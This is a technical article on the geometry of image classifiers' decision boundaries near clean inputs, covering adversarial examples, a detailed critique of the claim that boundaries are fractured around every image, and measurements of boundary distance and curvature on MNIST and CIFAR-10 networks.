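# Decision boundaries of neural networks near clean inputs: fractured regions, model disagreement and transferable adversarial examples

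## Decision regions, boundaries and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Since about 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled pictures. A trained network labels every possible picture of the right size, including those that look like static. It therefore divides the space of all such pictures into regions, one per label, and the surfaces where the regions meet are its decision boundary.

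The position of the decision boundaries determines how accurate the classifier is on new pictures and how easily someone can fool it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, for every network they studied and every picture they tried, they could find an imperceptible change that made the network mislabel the picture. So the boundary passes very close to pictures that the network labels correctly, and researchers have argued ever since about its shape there.

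### Images as points

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. If each value is scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the image becomes a point in the cube $[0,1]^{784}$. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, uses this format and has 60,000 training images in ten classes, one for each digit. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, also in ten classes: airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 coordinates. Both collections are tiny by current standards, but searching for a decision boundary on them takes little compute, and much of the work on boundary geometry uses them. Below, $d$ is the number of coordinates.

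A change to a picture is then an arrow $r$ from one point to another, and two measures of its size are common. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ greatly in high dimension. Digital images usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest change that a file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by one level, the L-infinity distance is about 0.004 and the L2 distance is the square root of 3,072 times that, about 0.22. The longest L2 distance in that cube, between opposite corners, is about 55.4.

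### Regions and the surfaces between them

The standard definitions appear in Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. A classifier with $L$ classes is a function $f$ that takes a point $x$ and returns $L$ scores, $f_1(x)$ to $f_L(x)$. The label is the class with the highest score. The decision region of class $i$ is the set of all points that get label $i$, and the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of points where

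$$f_i(x) = f_j(x).$$

One equation removes one dimension, so this set is normally a surface of dimension $d-1$. It would be a curve if pictures had two values and a sheet if they had three. For CIFAR-10, it has 3,071 dimensions.

With more than two classes, the equation alone also includes points where the label does not change. If the scores for cat and dog are both 0.2 and the score for ship is 0.6, cat and dog tie, but the label is "ship" on every side. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, therefore require that the tied scores also be the highest, which is the relevant definition for finding where labels change. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, define much the same set without using scores. In their definition, a point lies on the boundary if every ball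 around it, however small, contains two points with different labels.

The boundary distance of an image $x$ is the length of the shortest change $r$ for which $x + r$ reaches the boundary. Where the boundary is smooth, the shortest L2 change meets it at a right angle, because a change that met it at any other angle could be shortened by moving its endpoint along the boundary.

### A linear example

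For most networks nobody can compute the boundary distance exactly. For a linear classifier it takes one line. Let there be two classes, and let the sign of $w \cdot x + b$ fix the label, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel and $b$ is a constant. The boundary is the flat surface $w \cdot x + b = 0$, and the distance to it is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|},$$

with $\|w\|$ the Euclidean length of $w$. The shortest change points along $w$, or against it if the score is positive.

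For a two-pixel image $x = (0.8, 0.5)$, with $w = (3, -4)$ and $b = 0.6$, the score is $w \cdot x + b = 2.4 - 2.0 + 0.6 = 1$. The length of $w$ is 5, so the boundary is $1/5 = 0.2$ away. The shortest change that reaches it is $(-0.12, 0.16)$, which gives $(0.68, 0.66)$, where the score is zero. If only the first pixel can change, it must be lowered by about 0.33.

For L-infinity distance, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a method for estimating boundary distance, instead divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights, here 7. Every pixel then moves by the result, 1/7 or about 0.14, in whichever direction lowers the score.

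For a linear classifier, the smallest equal shift per pixel that reaches the boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so a small shift can be enough for a large image. Suppose an MNIST-sized picture has a score of 2 and each of the 784 weights is either 0.1 or −0.1. The absolute weights sum to 78.4, so a shift of about 0.026 per pixel, between six and seven grey levels out of 255, reaches the boundary. Each pixel changes only slightly, but all the changes move the score in the same direction and add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to this effect and demonstrates it on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. A shift of 0.25 per pixel, which leaves the digits readable to a person, raised the classifier's error rate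 from 1.6% to 99%.

In a linear classifier with ten classes, nine flat surfaces separate the predicted class from the others. The distance from a picture to the surface shared with class $k$ is the gap between the predicted class's score and class $k$'s score, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these nine distances is the boundary distance. A neural network has curved surfaces, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest of the resulting flat surfaces, and repeats until the label changes, though it may miss the shortest route. Any method that searches for a nearby change of label gives only an upper bound on the boundary distance, as Burfitt and colleagues caution about their own measurements. A search that finds no change of label does not prove that the boundary is far away.

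### Adversarial examples

A clean input is an unaltered picture from the data that the model classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a point close to a clean input that the model misclassifies although the true label has not changed. The term comes from Szegedy and colleagues.

An adversarial example must keep its true label, because a 3 that is changed enough becomes an 8, and a model that then answers "8" is correct. Many formal definitions omit this condition and require only a different label from the model within some small distance, on the assumption that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the assumption explicit for the linear case, where both the model and the truth have flat boundaries, by stating that adversarial examples exist if the true boundary is farther from the picture than the model's.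 In the two-pixel example, the model's boundary was 0.2 away. If the true boundary is 0.6 away, a step of 0.21 against $w$ changes the model's answer, but no step shorter than 0.6 can change the correct one.

An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. An attacker with full access to the model can compute the gradient, which describes how the error responds to small changes in each pixel, and use it to alter the image. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step, shifting every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. An attacker without full access can only submit images to the target model and observe its outputs, or train a separate model and attack that instead. An adversarial example found on the separate model transfers if it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues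 already observed transfer between networks they had trained on disjoint halves of MNIST.

Comparisons between models often vary only the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's initial weights, the order of its training images and which parts of the network, if any, are randomly switched off during training. Seeds tend to have little effect on accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST design with five seeds, four runs had a test error of 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%. These similar error rates don't show whether the five boundaries run through the same places, because test error depends only on the labels the models assign to the test images.

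Those five runs used adversarial training, which repeatedly generates new adversarial examples against the current network and trains on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues' early version gave clean and adversarial images equal weight in training, and the error on fast-gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Researchers can also take two networks of identical design, train only one of them adversarially, and measure how their boundaries differ.

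### Why the usual drawing misleads

Talks and papers about adversarial examples tend to use the same drawing. A winding curve separates a cloud of red dots from a cloud of blue ones, and an arrow moves a red dot across the curve towards the blue cloud. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) call this drawing "highly misleading" in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, and they make a good case.

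The main problem with drawing decision regions in a square is that every direction leads towards other pictures. Real pictures fill very little of the space of possible images. They lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many, judging by how far neural networks can compress them. Most of the independent directions from any photograph of a cat therefore lead off that surface, to points that resemble neither another cat nor a ship, and the drawing leaves these directions out. The boundary with "ship" can be very close to the cat, along a direction that looks like faint noise, even when the nearest picture of a ship is very far away.

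The drawing also misrepresents how often random changes cross a boundary. In the plane, a step of length 2 in a random direction, starting at distance 1 from a straight boundary, crosses it one time in three. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, concede that random changes would often cross the boundary in a drawing of their own. With a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the same step is spread over all the coordinates and typically moves only about 0.04 towards or away from the boundary. Crossing requires a movement of 1 towards it, about 28 standard deviations from the mean, so in practice a random step of that length never crosses. Real boundaries are not flat, so the distance to them in random directions has to be measured, but experiments suggest the same pattern. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits until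 people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Tests with random noise can therefore fail to reveal that an image is very close to the boundary.

Drawings made from real networks also need care. One method flattens the whole input space onto a page, but *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) points out that this distorts distances and can put points that are far apart on the same spot. The other method takes a flat slice through the space. A slice preserves distances but shows only two of thousands of directions, and the picture depends on which two. Patches of one label that look separate in the slice may join outside it, as two fingers join at the hand. Checking the whole space point by point isn't feasible either. A grid with 100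 points along each axis has 10,000 points in a plane, but in CIFAR-10's input space the number of points would have more than 6,000 digits.

### Questions about the shape near a clean input

In ordinarily trained networks, the decision boundary can lie very close to clean inputs. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports from the DeepFool experiments that, for a well-trained MNIST network, L-infinity changes below 0.1 fool it on over 90% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues took an ordinary network with 95.25% accuracy and allowed L2 changes of length 0.25, which is hardly more than one grey level per value if spread evenly. Accuracy fell to 1.91%, and to zero at length 0.5. An adversarially trained network of the same design started lower, at 90.83%, but kept 79.93% accuracy at length 0.25 and 65.4% at length 0.5. These figures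 rest on only 100 test images (1.91% is 2% of 95.25%, so it seems to represent two images still classified correctly), but the gap between the networks is far too wide for the small sample to matter.

The distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary doesn't describe the boundary's shape. A nearby boundary might come close in a single direction or stay close across dozens of independent directions, and Paiton and colleagues ask which it is and how the surface is shaped between those directions. Fawzi and colleagues ask whether each class forms one large connected region or many small separate ones. Shu, Xi and Kamhoua favour the second view close to the data, and call the boundary fractured, with many small misclassified regions around every clean input. Retraining a network with a different random seed hardly changes its accuracy, but the new boundary might follow the old one closely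 or lie in quite different places. Since adversarial examples often transfer between networks, the new boundary may follow the old one near some images and diverge from it near others.

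## The claim that the boundary is fractured around every clean image

Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network’s Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, argue that a neural network's boundary runs around every single image, and they regard the resulting fractures as the root cause of adversarial examples. People usually expect each class to have its own part of the space of images, with boundaries only where classes meet, so that a clean input well inside its class's part is surrounded only by points with the same label.

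An attack returns at most a few hundred separate points for one image, which leaves the space between them untested. Shu and colleagues therefore used the points to mark out boxes and tested images drawn from inside each box.

### From adversarial examples to a box

The procedure starts with one clean image, one trained network and one attack. The attack must produce at least 80 to 100 adversarial examples that all get the same wrong label, for instance altered pictures of a 1 that the network calls a 2. For each pixel that the attack changed, Shu and colleagues take the lowest and the highest value across these examples. The difference is the width of that pixel's range. They rank the pixels by width, keep the $b$ widest ranges, and leave every other pixel as it was in the clean image. The result is a $b$-dimensional box, or hyper-rectangle:

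$$R = [\min x_{(1)}, \max x_{(1)}] \times \cdots \times [\min x_{(b)}, \max x_{(b)}]$$

Here $x_{(1)}$ is the pixel with the widest range, and each minimum and maximum is taken over the adversarial examples. Then 1,000 images are drawn from the box and given to the attacked network and to other networks of the same design trained with different seeds.

For example, suppose a clean image has three pixels, (0.10, 0.50, 0.90), and an attack returns the adversarial examples (0.30, 0.45, 0.80), (0.40, 0.60, 0.80) and (0.35, 0.50, 0.81). The ranges of the three pixels have widths 0.10, 0.15 and 0.01. If we keep the two widest, the first pixel can vary from 0.30 to 0.40 and the second from 0.45 to 0.60, while the third returns to its clean value of 0.90. The resulting rectangle contains combinations the attack never tried, such as (0.40, 0.45, 0.90), but none of the three adversarial examples, because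 each of them changed the third pixel. The procedure discards the attack's most consistent change, a decrease of about 0.10 in the third pixel, because that pixel's value hardly varied across the examples.

So the attacked network may classify every point in its own box correctly. The choice of $b$ is also a matter of judgement. The paper sets it where the remaining ranges are narrow enough to count as constant, but the narrowest range kept varies from about half a grey level for one attack to eight grey levels for another.

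The attacks come from Foolbox, a public collection of attack programs. They include the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, which repeats that kind of step with limits on the change, and the Moment Iterative attack, which adds momentum to the repeated steps. NewtonFool lowers the network's probability for the correct label. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack balances the size of the change against its success, and the Pointwise attack changes as few pixels as possible. DeepFool and several other well-known attacks were excluded because they return too few different examples for one image.

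### Ten networks and one digit

In the main experiment, Shu and colleagues trained ten LeNets, small networks with two convolutional layers, on MNIST. They attacked the first one and built boxes around a test image of the digit 1. The table below gives the share of sampled images in each box that the networks misclassified. The last column gives the same share for the attack's own images, all of which fooled the attacked network.

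| Attack and wrong label | Pixels varied in the box | Box: attacked network | Box: other nine networks | Attack's own images: other nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 2 | 375 | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Basic iterative (L-infinity), 7 | 380 | 78.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Moment Iterative, 0 | 230 | 99.6% | 0% to 100% | 62% to 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 6 | 150 | 0% | 0% to 100% | 0% |
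| NewtonFool, 2 | 60 | 0% | 0% to 100% | 62% to 100% |
| Pointwise, 8 | 35 | 80.9% | 48% to 97.4% | 1% to 55% |

The fast gradient sign box fools only the network that the attack targeted. NewtonFool changed 403 pixels, and the images it produced fooled its target every time. In the NewtonFool box, only 60 of those pixels vary and the rest are back at their clean values. The target made no mistakes on samples from this box and four other networks made almost none, but the remaining five misclassified between 58% and 100% of the samples.

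Unlike the other boxes, the Pointwise box lets 35 pixels take any value from black to white, because the attack had spread its pixel values over almost the whole scale. Each sample is a 1 with 35 pixels of arbitrary grey. All ten networks misclassified a large share of these samples, although the attack's own images had often failed to fool the nine networks it had not targeted.

An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Response Surface and Uncertainty Regions* (Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, 2021), gives results for 29 boxes around the same digit, including the six in the table. Together, the boxes cover all nine wrong labels. In 18 of them, at least one network misclassified no more than 1% of the samples. In the other 11, every network misclassified at least 18%.

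The longer list also shows that networks can classify samples from a box very differently from the attack images used to build it. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced a set of images for each of the nine wrong labels, and every set fooled only the target network. But in the box built from the images with label 5, the target misclassified 4.7% of the samples, while seven other networks misclassified all of them.

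### Two other network designs

Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with five fully connected networks trained on MNIST, using Carlini and Wagner's attack. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. For a 5 that the target network misclassified as a 6, the box varied 230 pixels. The target misclassified 94% of the samples, and the other four networks misclassified none. For a 7 that the target misclassified as a 2, the box varied 440 pixels. Two of the five networks failed on these samples, the target on 82% and the third network on 78%. The third network had misclassified only 28% of the attack's own images.

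The last experiment uses CIFAR-10 and MobileNet, a deeper network designed to use little memory. The basic iterative method altered a photograph of an airplane until the attacked MobileNet labelled it "deer", changing 3,017 of the 3,072 values. The altered images also fooled the third of the five networks 88% of the time, but never fooled the other three. The next step was to build a series of boxes with more and more dimensions, up to 2,000. From about 200 dimensions, the attacked MobileNet misclassified every sample, while the fifth network classified every sample correctly. The second and fourth networks made more mistakes and then fewer as the number of dimensions grew, though neither had misclassified any of the attack's own images.

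### The picture of cracks

Shu and colleagues group the boxes by which networks misclassify samples in them. In the fast gradient sign box, the attacked network misclassifies most samples and another network labels them correctly. In the NewtonFool box, the attacked network is right and others are wrong. They count both as uncertainty regions because networks with different seeds disagree there. They call a box a transferable adversarial region if all the networks misclassify a significant share of its samples, as in the Pointwise box. They set no threshold for "most" or a "significant" share.

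Their sketch of the result shows the clean image as a dot in the middle of a circle, with short line segments, which they call small "cracks", scattered around it. Solid segments mark places where the attacked network errs, alone or with all the others, and dashed ones mark places where it is right but some other network errs. The sketch doesn't plot measured positions.

The claim also simplifies what happens inside a box. In the Pointwise box, the third network misclassifies 48% of the samples and the sixth misclassifies 97.4%. The sixth is therefore wrong where the third is right in at least 49% of the box, so about half of this "transferable adversarial" region is uncertain by the paper's own definition. The ten percentages also don't guarantee that any image fools all ten networks. The shares classified correctly add up to 162%, which is enough to cover the whole box if they overlap little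 enough. Some images probably did fool all ten, but confirming this would require checking the results image by image.

The thinness of the cracks also comes from the method. When a box varies 60 pixels, the procedure holds the other 724 fixed, so the box has no width in those directions. The misclassified region around it may be thick in all of them, though the paper conjectures that such regions have zero probability.

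### Networks that differ in more than their seeds

If the ten LeNets differed only in their seeds, their test errors should be close together, as they were in the five runs of Goodfellow and colleagues. Shu and colleagues report errors of 3.3%, 3.5%, 2.5%, 1.9%, 1.7%, 1.5%, 1.3%, 1.2%, 1.2% and 1.2% for networks 1 to 10. On 10,000 test images, the second network makes 350 mistakes and the tenth makes 120, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. Shu and colleagues nevertheless describe the ten as similar in performance.

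The order of these ten numbers is also odd. A random shuffle would put them this close to descending order about once in 75,000 times. Sorting the networks would not produce this order, because it would have put the one with 3.5% first. Training each network for longer than the one before would produce such a sequence, but the paper reports no such difference, and there may be another explanation.

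Whatever the cause, the difference in fit seems to affect the results. In the NewtonFool box, the five networks with the highest test errors misclassify almost nothing, and the other five misclassify 58% or more of the samples. In the Carlini and Wagner box for label 5, the three least accurate networks misclassify between 0% and 13.5%, and the other seven misclassify everything. The pattern is reversed in one of the basic iterative boxes for label 0, where the four least accurate networks misclassify between 12.7% and 86.8%, and the other six misclassify 2% or less. Not every box divides this way, but these three are poor evidence that a change of seed moves the boundary, because they may instead reflect how far training had progressed.

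The experiments with the other two designs don't have this problem. The five fully connected networks have test errors between 1.76% and 1.83%, and the five MobileNets between 7.27% and 7.67%. Networks of the same design still disagree almost completely in some boxes. These experiments are therefore better evidence of disagreement between seeds than the LeNet experiment, even though they cover only three images.

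In nine of the 29 boxes in the 2021 version, the ten networks misclassify nearly the same share of the samples, which raises a different doubt. The shares run from 40.6% to 46.1% for one basic iterative box with label 2, and from 35.1% to 38.9% for another with label 8. Scoring a single network on ten batches of 1,000 random samples would give about that much variation. Such close agreement is surprising for networks with a nearly threefold range in test error, particularly since the attack's own images for label 2 fooled only the target. The networks may share that part of the boundary, but an error in the evaluation, such as scoring one network ten times, would produce the same pattern. The 2022 paper includes none of these nine boxes, which leaves the Pointwise box as its only example of a transferable adversarial region.

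### Distances that look squared

The claim is about the region close to a clean input, so the distances matter, and many of those that Shu and colleagues list can't be L2 distances. The Pointwise attack's images change at most 40 pixels, each by at most 1, so their L2 distance from the clean image is at most $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. Shu and colleagues list distances from 12.5 to 26.5 for them. For the altered airplane they list distances up to 288, but no two points in the cube of possible images are more than 55.4 apart.

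The printed numbers would make sense if they were squared distances. If 35 pixels take uniformly random values, the squared distance from any clean image averages at most 35/3, or about 11.7, which is consistent with the printed average of 10.0 for the Pointwise box. At least one row must contain another mistake, because the smallest distance for the Moment Iterative attack is printed as 43.8 and the largest as 43.3.

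If the printed values are squares, the average distance from the clean image is about 2.3 for the NewtonFool box, 3.8 for the fast gradient sign box and 8.1 for the 2,000-dimensional airplane box. The reported finding that samples from the boxes lie closer to the clean image than the attacks' own images would still hold, but the gap would be smaller. Samples from the airplane box would be half as far away as the attack's images, rather than the quarter suggested by the printed values. In the NewtonFool and the Carlini and Wagner boxes, the smaller change no longer fools the attacked network at all, so it isn't a better attack on that network.

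Even after this correction, the airplane box is far from the image. A distance of 8.1 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 37 grey levels. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues tested had zero accuracy at a distance of 0.5. If the MobileNets are at all similar, their boundary lies much closer to the airplane than the box does, so the box can't reveal much about the boundary's shape where it is closest to the image.

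The circle in the drawing has the same problem. For the digit 1, Shu and colleagues set its radius to 6 and exclude boxes farther out. By the printed distances, only the NewtonFool box lies wholly inside the circle, and the attacked network makes no mistakes in that box. Part of the Pointwise box is also inside, but no box in the 2022 paper is evidence for the segments where the attacked network is wrong and another network is right. If 6 is a true distance and the printed distances are squared, the radius in printed units is 36, and all six boxes fit inside the circle.

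Under either reading, the 2021 tables supply the missing evidence of misclassified points fairly close to the digit. By the printed distances, six of the 29 boxes lie wholly inside the circle, and the attacked network misclassifies samples in five of them. In one Carlini and Wagner box, at a printed distance of about 3.1, it misclassifies 92.9% of the samples, while the other nine networks misclassify none. The 2022 paper omits this box.

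### Would a smooth boundary give the same results?

The experiments support a fractured boundary only if a smooth one would have produced different results. The simplest smooth boundary is flat, so the linear classifier from the previous section can serve as a check. Its score is $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.6$, and it correctly labelled the two-pixel image (0.8, 0.5), which lies 0.2 from the boundary. Suppose an attack on that image leads to a box in which the first pixel runs from 0.64 to 0.68 and the second from 0.67 to 0.71. The score is negative at all four corners, so the classifier mislabels the whole box.

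A second linear classifier, with the score $5x_1 - 3$, also labels the clean image correctly and has the same boundary distance, 0.2. Its score is at least 0.2 everywhere in the box, so it labels the whole box correctly. The two classifiers disagree as completely as the LeNets do in the fast gradient sign box, but each boundary is a single straight line without cracks.

The other outcomes can also occur without fractures. If the second classifier's line ran almost parallel to the first one's, both would mislabel the box. When the procedure resets some pixels to their clean values, the box can move back across the attacked classifier's boundary and end up, or stay, on the wrong side of another classifier's boundary. The 2021 version reached all nine wrong labels from one digit, but this is not evidence of fractures, since a linear classifier with ten classes also has nine flat surfaces around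 its predicted class.

The errors of the second and fourth MobileNets first rise and then fall as the box gains dimensions. This is the closest the results come to a sign of folding, but a flat boundary could produce the same pattern, because each added dimension shifts another colour value, and a shift chosen to fool one network can raise or lower another network's score. The attacked MobileNet misclassifies every sample from about 200 dimensions to 2,000, as it would if there were one broad misclassified region. If the region were a small crack, the network would classify samples beyond its edge correctly, but none of the boxes in this range contains such a sample.

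Demonstrating cracks would require following straight lines out of the boxes and finding that the correct label soon returns on every side. Another possible test is whether paths of misclassified points connect boxes with the same wrong label. The paper reports neither test. Apart from adding dimensions, its experiments sample only inside the boxes, which can establish that misclassified points exist there but not that the region around them is small or separate.

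### Which images and which directions

Shu and colleagues report similar results for many training and test images, but they give detailed results for only four, the 1, the 5, the 7 and the airplane. Four images are little evidence for a claim about every clean image. Szegedy and colleagues had already found an adversarial example for every image they tried, so we should expect some misclassified point near each image. The fractured shape is the new part of the claim, and it depends on the boxes.

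The attacks also determine where the boxes are placed. Because an attack searches only for misclassified points, the boxes can't show how many misclassified regions an image has around it or how much of its neighbourhood they fill. The paper acknowledges that its approach depends on existing attacks and works with low-resolution images. It also notes that random sampling around an image doesn't produce adversarial examples, which suggests that most of the neighbourhood is classified correctly.

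The choice of attacks is also limited, because the procedure needs about a hundred different examples from each one. This rules out DeepFool, the attack in Foolbox that aims most directly at the nearest boundary. More generally, He, Li and Song argue in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* that examining more directions and greater distances better describes how adversarial examples relate to the network than studying only small balls or low-dimensional subspaces around an image. A box that varies 35 or 60 of 784 pixels is one of those low-dimensional subspaces.

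In 2021 Shu and colleagues claimed that each clean image has "infinitely many" adversarial images, while the 2022 abstract refers to "a lot more" than the attacks generate. The phrase "infinitely many" adds little, because any box of nonzero width contains infinitely many points, as does the region beyond a flat boundary.

Neither version seems to have a published replication. A useful one would train the networks to equal accuracy, choose the clean images at random and report true L2 distances. It would also run the procedure on linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat, to see how many "cracks" it finds there.

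## How far away the boundary is, and how curved

The airplane box that Shu and colleagues sampled lay far beyond the nearest part of the boundary, so it showed little about the boundary's shape near the image. A more direct approach is to measure the boundary's distance and curvature in many directions. A flat boundary provides a baseline, because the shortest distance to it determines the distance in every other direction.

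### Random directions

Suppose the boundary is flat and the shortest change that reaches it has length $r$ and direction $n$. Now follow another direction $u$, where $u$ and $n$ both have length 1. A step of length $t$ along $u$ moves only $t\,|u \cdot n|$ towards the boundary, or away from it, in which case we turn round. It arrives when

$$t = \frac{r}{|u \cdot n|}.$$

In $d$ dimensions, the squares of the components of $u$ add up to 1. If $u$ is random, each square averages $1/d$ by symmetry, so $|u \cdot n|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The boundary is therefore roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as far away in a random direction as in the direction where it is closest. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove this for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* and extend it to boundaries that curve only slightly.

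For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4. If the shortest distance to the boundary is 0.25, a step in a random direction must have a length of about 14 to reach it. If each change is spread evenly over the colour values, the shortest one alters each value by about one grey level and the random one by about 64.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is only a typical value, and the distance varies widely between random lines. With the same flat boundary, about one random line in twenty reaches it within a distance of 7, half reach it only after 20, and one in twenty only after 220. The last figure is four times the diagonal of the cube of possible images, and many random lines therefore leave the cube before they reach the boundary.

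Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also consider an attacker who picks $m$ random directions and looks for the shortest combination of them that changes the network's classification. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 31 random directions, about 1% of the 3,072, the distance drops from 14 to 2.5. They tested the rule on 1,000 images for each of four networks, two LeNets and two larger networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The average distance stayed within 10% of the prediction down to $m = d/100$. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of 34% for MNIST at $m = d/100$. Their table has no entry for a single random direction, where the scatter should be widest.

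Restricting an attack to a subspace increases the required change more under L-infinity distance than under L2. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that an attack's success within an $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space depends on the permitted change multiplied by $(m/d)^{1/q}$, where $q$ is 2 for L2 and 1 for L-infinity. Under L-infinity, an attacker limited to a tenth of the pixels therefore needs ten times the shift per pixel. In the earlier linear example with 784 equal-sized weights, the required shift would rise from 0.026 to 0.26.

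### Curvature and its sign

On a curved boundary, the shortest distance no longer determines the others. To measure the bending at a boundary point, take the direction at right angles to the surface and a direction $v$ of length 1 along it. The plane through both cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature in direction $v$ is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at the point. If $F$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, then

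$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^{\mathsf T} H v}{\|\nabla F\|},$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient of $F$ and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Every smooth boundary point has $d-1$ principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface that includes the most and least curved ones. For CIFAR-10 there are 3,071, and their average is the mean curvature.

With this sign convention, curvature is positive where the boundary curves around the side containing the image and negative where it bulges towards the image. For example, if the correct region is a ball of radius $R$, every principal curvature of its boundary is $1/R$. Paiton and colleagues use the same formula but describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward" towards the image, which a reader could mistake for a bulge.

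Positive curvature puts the boundary within reach in more directions. Suppose an image is 0.25 from the boundary and moves at right angles to the shortest path there. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it. If the boundary curves around the image with a radius of 2, the image reaches it after a distance of $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 0.25 - 0.25^2}$, or about 0.97. If the boundary bulges towards the image, moving sideways takes the image farther from it.

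The proof by Fawzi and colleagues assumes a very flat boundary. Even with the most favourable constants, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least $5d/m$ times the distance from the input to the boundary, which is 500 times for $m = d/100$. They define this radius as that of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary at its most curved point. They didn't estimate it in the full space, but drew two-dimensional slices for three networks, where the boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of two different classes met. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule could also hold for more curved boundaries, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the condition is met.

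Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out, the curvature is therefore zero or undefined everywhere. To get a useful measure, researchers either estimate how much the boundary bends over a short distance or use a smoother function.

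### Fifty directions from each image

A random direction from an input rarely meets the decision boundary near its closest point. To study the nearby part of the boundary, Paiton and colleagues searched for many mutually perpendicular directions that each reach it after a short distance. They compared an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. Both networks classified all 100 images correctly.

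For each image, an optimiser searched for a short change that made the network err while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. It then searched for more short changes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and stopped at 50. It found all 50 for every image. The search was greedy, meaning that it never revised an earlier choice.

Paiton and colleagues then examined the space between these directions. They drew 100 random linear combinations of the first few directions and used binary search to find the boundary along each one. They repeated this with more directions, up to all 50.

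Earlier methods chose perpendicular directions and then clipped any pixel value outside the permitted range, which changes the angles between the directions. For a black image with two pixels, the changes (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are perpendicular, but clipping turns the second into (0.3, 0), at 45 degrees to the first. Paiton and colleagues tested the methods of Tramèr and colleagues (2017) and of He, Li and Song on 100 MNIST images, and found no exactly perpendicular pair after clipping. They therefore regard Tramèr and colleagues' dimension counts as resting on "ill-defined subspaces". That seems too strong, because the clipped directions in the example still span a plane, so losing the right angle did not reduce the dimension.

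### How slowly the distance grows

The results include each network's accuracy when the permitted change has a fixed length and must follow one particular direction. The table converts these accuracies into the number of images fooled, out of 100:

| Longest permitted L2 change | Ordinary network: 1st direction | 5th | 10th | Adversarially trained network: 1st direction | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
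| 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 85 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the first direction typically reaches the boundary at a little over 0.1, and the tenth reaches it within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images. With ten random directions, by the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule, the shortest combined change that reaches the boundary would be about 17.5 times the boundary distance, or 1.75 for an image 0.1 from the boundary.

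The boundary is also close along random combinations of the chosen directions. For one image, Paiton and colleagues report an average distance of 0.093 across the 50-dimensional subspace. The distance generally grows fastest over the first few dimensions, then more slowly, without sudden jumps. For a few images, though, the boundary is much farther away between the chosen directions than along them.

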